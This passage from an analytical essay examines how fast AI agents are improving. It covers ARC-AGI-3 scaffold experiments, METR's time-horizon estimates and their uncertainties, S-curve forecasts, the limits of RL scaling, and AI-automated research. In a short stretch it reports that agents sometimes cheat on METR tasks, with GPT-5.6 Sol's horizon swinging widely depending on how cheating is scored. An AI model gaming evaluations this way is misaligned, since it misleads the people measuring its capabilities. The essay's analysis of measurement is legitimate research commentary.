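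The other reading is that scaffold gains are real but temporary, because developers train the next model to work without the scaffold. Schema-following is the clearest case. Bölük also found that the weakest models gained most from his editing format, as one would expect if stronger models had already learned to handle awkward tools. But training can also make a model dependent on a scaffold. Astra still performed much worse when a test removed its retained reasoning.

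Some gains are specific to one test and provide little evidence about agents in general. In work with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game inside a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold's builders had supplied a strategy for the first game, and it did not transfer. Extra software can also hurt performance. One winner of a milestone prize in the ARC Prize (2026) competition got its best score with all its extra software switched off.

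Running the same scaffold change on several generations of models would help to separate these readings. Let *P* be a model's score in a plain scaffold and *I* its score in an improved one, both as fractions of the maximum. The share of the missing score that the improvement recovers is

*r* = (*I* − *P*) / (1 − *P*).

If training absorbs a fix, *r* for that fix should fall from one generation of models to the next. Easy gains could still continue, because developers might be finding new fixes just as quickly. To test whether they are, developers would also have to spend the same effort on each model, say two weeks, looking for new improvements. If the best *r* they found kept falling, the supply of easy fixes would be shrinking. If it held steady while *r* for the old fixes fell, new bottlenecks would be replacing old ones.

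There are two rough comparisons of neighbouring generations on ARC-AGI-3. One uses OpenAI's two settings, and the other uses NOOA, a general agent scaffold from the chip company NVIDIA that adds its own memory and skills system.

| Scaffold change | Model | Plain | Improved | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 96% |
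| NOOA | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 50.2% | 50% |
| NOOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 85.1% | 84% |

Both Astra scores here are at maximum reasoning effort. In each pair, the newer model gained more from the same kind of change, which is the opposite of what absorption predicts. A more capable model may make better use of a good memory.

The comparisons are loose, though. Sol's scores in the first pair come from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones it used for Astra. NVIDIA measured its own scaffold, while the plain scores beside it come from the official harness. Using Sol's plain score on the public games would only lower its *r* from 84% to 83%. But all four rows concern three closely spaced models from one company, on a test that rewards memory. By the same measure, METR's scaffold work in 2024 recovered about 11% of the missing score, and SWE-agent about 8%.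 Those were different tests with less restrictive starting points, so the rise since then is not a trend.

ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question for later models, because their scores are too close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97% by November 2026, without labelling the harness. A better test would use ordinary work hard enough to leave room for improvement in both scaffolds. Software repair is a good candidate, since SWE-agent's interface and the bare command line both still exist. Running both on every major model since GPT-4 Turbo, with fresh problems, would show whether the fixes of 2024 still matter. Testing the editing and memory changes of 2026 alongside them would show whether newer fixes have taken their place.

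## METR's time horizon, 2019 to 2026

Each scaffold experiment isolates one change to one model, but how fast agents improve also depends on new models and new training. METR's time horizon reflects the combined effect of scaffolds, models and training. It is measured in human working time, so GPT-2 from 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview from 2026 can appear on the same chart.

### From task times to a horizon

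METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and typically has about four of them attempt each task. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's public data, reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks because they had no usable human times.

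The agent then gets the same instructions. METR runs it six times on every task, a program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of completing it. Fitting the curve to the runs gives *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

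Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. Second-hand reports put its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. These two figures determine *β*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. 720 minutes is 3.36 doublings of 70 minutes, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.36, or about 0.41.

The curve also gives an expected success rate for tasks of any other length. A 2-hour task is 2.58 doublings shorter than the horizon, so its expected success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41 × 2.58)), or about 74%. The rate is about 56% for an 8-hour task and about 40% for a 24-hour task.

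The curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length lowering the odds of success by only about a third. The shallow slope and the small number of long tasks make the horizon hard to estimate precisely. If Opus 4.6 completed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the same curve would put its horizon at nearly 24 hours.

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent itself would usually work for less than 12 hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an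 employee who already knows the code would usually be faster.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human testers are a small and biased sample. Both problems affect the meaning of a 12-hour horizon more than they affect the trend. If the testers were too slow by the same factor on every task, correcting for this would shrink all the horizons by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would change if the human times were wrong by different factors on short and long tasks. This is a real possibility, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

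### The record to spring 2026

The 50% horizon grew from a few minutes to more than half a day in about three years:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
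| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's result: May 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable above 16 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first published because, in January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

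To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the best horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The result depends on where the line starts:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

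(METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns.)

On both the old and new tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the fit starts later, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration, though they did make it look larger. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap substantially, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new.

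In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how its curve fitting applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from settling on extreme values. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. The doubling times and all but the last two values in the first table date from before the correction. At an 89-day pace, the horizon doubles a little over six times between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A 20% cut would remove about a third of one doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days.

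Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared this with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs to improve only a little to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so their time horizons may have exaggerated their progress.

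It does not account for the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, well past the easy stretch, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's scale and propose better estimates for the models in the middle of the range, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

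The most recent measurements are less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is two doublings in six months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over that period could be anywhere from about eight months to about six weeks. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and Lee concludes that the extra acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

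The finding that growth was faster in 2024 and 2025 is based on more models and shorter tasks. METR's measurements up to spring 2026 show acceleration and no sign of a slowdown. The acceleration began as companies expanded reinforcement learning.

### Where the tasks run out

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By February 2026 there were few tasks that the strongest agents usually failed, and METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The longest tasks in that set take people about 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

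A slowdown would have to show in the range that warning covers. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after Opus 4.6, close to the rate since 2023, the best agent would have a horizon of 12 × 2² = 48 hours eight months later, in October 2026. If progress slowed to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would be 12 × 2^(8/7), or about 26 hours, and both values are above the limit.

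The existing tasks could do little to separate the agent with the 48-hour horizon from the one with the 26-hour horizon. With *β* at 0.41, as in the curve for Opus 4.6, the first would complete about 74% of 8-hour tasks and 57% of 30-hour tasks, and the second about 67% and 48%. Over all 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the difference is two or three tasks, which is about as large as the standard error from having so few tasks. Running each agent more often would add little, because repeated runs of one agent on one task usually agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases.

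Cheating makes the range even wider. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, differ only in how cheating is scored. A third way of scoring it gives 71 hours, according to second-hand reports. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, the trend from Opus 4.6 would have predicted about 24 hours in June. The same runs therefore look like a plateau under the lowest estimate and an enormous acceleration under the highest.

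One way around the ceiling is to demand a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the excitement over Mythos Preview on the grounds that 50% is a low bar and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room at 80%. The figures for Opus 4.6 support this, since its 80% horizon of 70 minutes is well within the range METR can measure. They also complicate METR's statement that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about ten times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models Kwa and colleagues tested. At the old ratio, its 80% horizon would have been roughly two hours or more, so by this stricter standard Opus 4.6 was about one doubling below what its headline figure suggests.

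METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, while models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

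Continued exponential growth is evidence against a plateau, but weaker evidence against a slowdown, because a horizon that doubles only every seven months is also growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian describe another problem with longer tasks, which is that nobody knows whether difficulty for AI rises with human time beyond 30 hours as it does below that. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon's growth will seem to slow even though agents are improving as fast as before. If difficulty levels off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, small improvements will make the horizon jump.

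### An exponential or an S-curve

New technologies often follow an S-curve, in which growth is exponential at first, then bends and levels off. The simplest S-curve for the horizon is

*h* = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*d* − *d*₀))),

where *d* is the date, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *d*₀ is the date of the bend, or inflection point. At the bend the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before the bend, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula becomes *L* exp(*k*(*d* − *d*₀)), an ordinary exponential.

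The S-curve falls below this exponential by exactly the fraction *h*/*L*. Suppose agents can never exceed a horizon of 160 hours. When they reach 16 hours, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential, and METR's March correction changed some of its estimates by twice that much. At 80 hours the S-curve is 50% below, which is one full doubling. METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so they can't distinguish a ceiling of 160 hours from no ceiling.

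METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and because small changes in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that a close fit to an exponential does not rule out a later slowdown.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the horizon's growth had already begun to slow. It fits an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The leading model at that date, o3, had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's old tasks. Since an S-curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, this one would level off at a little over three hours.

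It did not hold over the next few months. On the same older set of tasks, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval wide enough to include three hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and on the new set of tasks even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours.

The curve had fitted the earlier data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which measures errors in proportion to the horizon. In minutes, a prediction of 10 for GPT-4, about twice its measured horizon, is wrong by only 5, while a prediction for Codex-Max that is 10% too low is wrong by 17 and counts about twelve times as much once squared. The last few models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair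 and that they tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

Their second model gives a reason for a bend. It treats the horizon as the base ability a model gets from its initial training and ordinary post-training, multiplied by the added ability to reason at length before answering. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the two multiply, the rise of reasoning can keep total growth close to exponential after the base ability has started to level off. The fit places the bend for base ability in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026.

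Ge and colleagues also proved a general version of the argument for any number of technologies with evenly spaced bends. Total growth is exponential before the first bend and slows as each technology passes its bend. After the last bend, total ability is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can grow at most fourfold without another technology. On this account, METR's long exponential comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, and anyone who extends the line is assuming that more will arrive soon enough to sustain it.

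On METR's data, the two-part model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. Both forecasts were too low by early 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from the 173 minutes METR gave for Codex-Max, it would have been less than four hours in February, when METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's November results suggest there was no plateau after July either, and OpenAI's October figures confirm this on a different set of tasks. But five months is a short test, and Ge and colleagues offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

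The model is also hard to refute, because if progress continues, its supporters can attribute the extra growth to a new breakthrough. Testing it would require defining "breakthrough" in advance, then checking whether agents kept improving without one.

### Other measures of the pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids the problem of task length by combining many benchmark results into one score without converting them into human time. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. In METR's data, estimated ability rises linearly when the time horizon grows exponentially, so a steady yearly gain in points corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time. The index therefore shows neither a slowdown nor further acceleration in 2026. Marcus similarly notes that Mythos Preview was not far off the index's trend.

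Public models may give an incomplete picture. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated that the company's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, looking only at public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, though this evidence covers only one company and relies on an index that the company built.

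The UK AI Security Institute, which tests agents on cybersecurity tasks, also reported in May 2026 that recent models were above its earlier trend. This agrees with METR's record up to the spring but does not cover the later months, when METR's tasks were too short.

The most serious challenge comes from work inside the AI companies. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks have clear, automatically scored answers and that real research is much messier. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. By November OpenAI had newer figures, and he revised his claim to say that the length of real tasks agents complete 80% of the time was growing, but far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict.

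The figures themselves, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, show a clear improvement between March and October. METR's formula can turn them into rough horizons by treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
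| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's rate since 2023 and faster than its long-run rate. The implied 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The same results support both Naam's claim and the claim that agents are still improving quickly. Success rose sharply on long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so the range of tasks the agent can do reliably hardly grew.

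The 80% values are the less reliable part of this calculation because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks much shorter than any in the table. OpenAI's researchers may also have given better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But the flattening matches the widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6, which is another company's model and was measured on different tasks.

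## The growth of reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizon began to grow faster in 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models and companies started to put much more computing power into RL. If RL caused the acceleration, the faster pace may be a one-time gain. RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training, so a company could multiply it by ten, and then by ten again, without spending much more in total, but that becomes impossible once RL is a large part of the cost.

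The case for a slowdown based on RL is stronger than the one based on easy fixes. Fixing simple faults probably accounts for less than half of the growth up to GPT-5. RL could account for much more, because it also reduces reasoning and planning errors.

### How practice removes faults

Suppose a company uses the leap-year task for training, and the model attempts it eight times. Two attempts pass the tests. In the other six, the model makes a badly formatted tool call that ends the attempt at once, gives up, or changes the wrong line. The checker scores the successes 1 and the failures 0. A common version of RL then subtracts the group's average, here 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes every step of the successful attempts slightly more likely and every step of the failed ones slightly less likely.

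Attempts with broken commands seldom pass, so broken commands become rarer without anyone having to write a rule about brackets. If the model used a wrong file path in a successful attempt, then read the error message and corrected itself, such corrections become more likely too. Giving up early scores 0, so the model learns to keep going. In 2024 developers dealt with the same faults by hand, for example by requiring absolute paths.

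If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones for each new model. They also depend on the checker to catch mistakes. If the tests missed that a patch gives every February 29 days, the patch would score 1 and training would reinforce the mistake.

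RL makes poor use of computing power. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to correct, while an RL attempt of many thousand tokens may yield a single score. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

It has still worked well. Programmers began trusting agents with whole projects in December 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reports seeing no progress on the abilities that sceptics considered missing, such as learning on the job. The best explanation he has found is that more computing power and more RL made errors at each step rare enough for agents to get through long tasks. He adds that AI improves fastest where software can check the results,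 as one would expect if RL were the cause. The companies publish too little about their training to confirm that explanation.

### From 1% of the budget to half

Let pretraining cost 100 units in every generation of models, while RL starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold each time:

| Generation | Pretraining | RL | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
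| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL together double the total cost of training, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. By the third generation RL is half of that cost, so even a company that moved its whole training budget into RL could only double its RL spending. After that, RL can grow only as fast as total training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At five times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

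Ord's estimates imply that RL grew much faster than this at first, about tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again from o3 to GPT-5, or roughly a hundredfold in a year. By a rough calculation, the slowdown to fivefold a year could lengthen the doubling time of agents' horizon from four months to five and a half. The horizon used to double every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, and more recently every four months, or 3 times a year. If RL supplied the extra 1.3 doublings while growing a hundredfold, each tenfold increase added about 0.64 of a doubling. Fivefold growth would then add only about 0.45 doublings a year, for a total of 2.2.

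This is a mild slowdown. If pretraining had stalled and RL had supplied all three doublings, the pace would drop much further, to about one doubling a year. Both figures assume that each tenfold increase in RL keeps bringing the same gain, that RL methods don't improve and that companies find no new source of progress.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Ord bases his own estimate of the returns on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in the computation o1 used while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in the computation used for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL computation. A later graph for o3 roughly fits this, with a rise from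 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Other researchers estimate that such a step improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more compute when answering. Ord calculates that matching it with RL takes twice as many tenfold increases, which means a millionfold increase in RL. He thought that by October 2025 companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that RL for its model Grok 4 already used as much compute as pretraining, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He wrote that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

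Companies could still let models reason for longer, but each use would then cost more. In Ord's example, the first reasoning models produced about 30 times as much text as the models they came from. If longer tasks keep requiring more reasoning, agents could become more capable while their newest abilities remain too expensive for most work.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but questions both the 10,000-fold figure and the lasting cost. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In another, much smaller-scale study, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so a 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold one.

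Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Falling prices ease Ord's worry about lasting costs more than his worry about the pace, because the newest abilities would still be expensive when they appeared. The possible improvement in RL methods matters more for the pace, but the evidence for it is thin.

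In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies had about one tenfold increase in RL left before it matched pretraining. They could then afford another, since OpenAI had already spent about ten times more than usual on pretraining GPT-4.5. He also expected that METR's horizon might keep rising, because cost isn't part of the measure. The steady growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 doesn't contradict him, since he expected only a small change that year, and his main forecast, for 2027 onward, is still untested.

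### Other forecasts and the record

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, forecasts a slightly earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. It estimates the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. In one scenario, the doubling time returns to the old seven months by the end of 2026. Even then, agents would keep their earlier gains. Two years at three and a half months per doubling give 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace, so horizons would stay about ten times longer than if the pace had never increased.

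OpenAI's results on its own research tasks suggest that the seven-month pace had not returned by October 2026. They imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months from March to October, which is close to the mild slowdown in the calculation above, but they cover only two groups of tasks at one company. The 80% horizon fits the essay's prediction better. One commenter reads METR's 80% results as showing little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as RL grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. OpenAI's figures also suggest a slowdown, since they imply that the 80% horizon hardly moved.

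In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt suggested in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been a one-time rise at o3. He had thought a large increase in RL might bring agents to an eight-hour horizon by then. The horizon doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, about every 135 days compared with 185, but he saw no very large jump. He expected it to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

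His forecast, starting from METR's revised figure of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, gives about 7.5 hours for February 2026 and 11 hours for May. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Agents therefore probably improved faster than he expected, although the wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes his value. The evidence for a one-time rise is mixed. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 as a whole but faster than the earlier doubling time of seven months.

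Patel expects RL to run into a different limit, the number of skills that companies have to train separately. He recalls a biologist whose work includes judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so training a model for each would cost more than it was worth. If he is right, agents should improve quickly at common work such as coding and slowly at everything else.

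A commenter on Patel's essay answers that a model might learn to handle unfamiliar settings by practicing in enough different ones, much as it learned common sense from pretraining. Groups of agents might also learn to build their own training tasks, which would make training one skill at a time much cheaper. To decide between these views, we would need to know how much training on checkable tasks improves other work, and Wiblin found almost no public evidence on that. The success of coding agents since December 2025 doesn't refute Patel, because coding is the skill companies have put the most effort into training.

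### If computing power grows more slowly

All these forecasts assume that total compute keeps growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what happens if it doesn't. In their model the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

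d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) *E*^*λ*

The parameter *λ* sets how much running more experiments helps, and a *β* above zero means each further percentage improvement is harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, because better algorithms also depend on having more chips for experiments. If the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year, then slowing compute growth to twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, would stretch the doubling time to 14 months.

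Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used similar training methods but different amounts of compute. Their horizons rose with compute along nearly straight lines on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues consider the result consistent with their model but not decisive.

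They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, agents reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Nobody can check those dates yet, but one of the model's assumptions has already failed. They assumed that the horizon would grow at a constant rate as long as compute did, but the horizon's growth sped up without a matching rise in compute. The growth of RL could have caused a one-time improvement in efficiency, after which the old relationship between compute and the horizon might return. Compute may also matter less than they assumed.

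The prediction that compute growth will slow has firmer support. Wiblin notes that AI companies have been taking chips from other uses, such as phones and games, and by 2030 will use a huge fraction of all chips produced. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum essay, predicts that funding will run short after about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. In that case, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

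Progress would continue even if spending slowed. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms add a factor of 3 a year and better hardware a factor of 1.4, which together give about a tenfold increase every 1.6 years even if spending stays level as a share of the economy. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the same algorithmic gains give a tenfold increase in about ten months. Level spending would therefore roughly halve the pace. It would slow progress further if Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress also needs more chips.

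### Agents as AI researchers

Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI systems will do enough of the research to make up for slower growth in chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to contribute. In recent years, research effort (people and chips for experiments) and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those seven points would have to make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

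Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. At 9%, seven points would make research only about 1.9 times as productive, and the rest would have to come from more people and more chips. If the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, progress would continue but slow down.

The 9% depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave about four times. However, Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls their calibration "very loose" and says that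 a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

Agents may also begin with the easy research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Some easy gains run out quickly. If low-level code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, even a perfect agent can only double its speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a recent record to improve and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because earlier contestants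 had already found the easiest gains.

More code does not bring an equal increase in research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Wiblin summarises it, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee produces eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at only about 1.9 times the earlier pace. In the pessimistic case Wiblin describes, a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back even after agents have replaced the staff. A researcher told him that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the pace of progress in the field has stayed roughly constant. Wiblin says fully automated research might only double that pace, or might raise it twentyfold.

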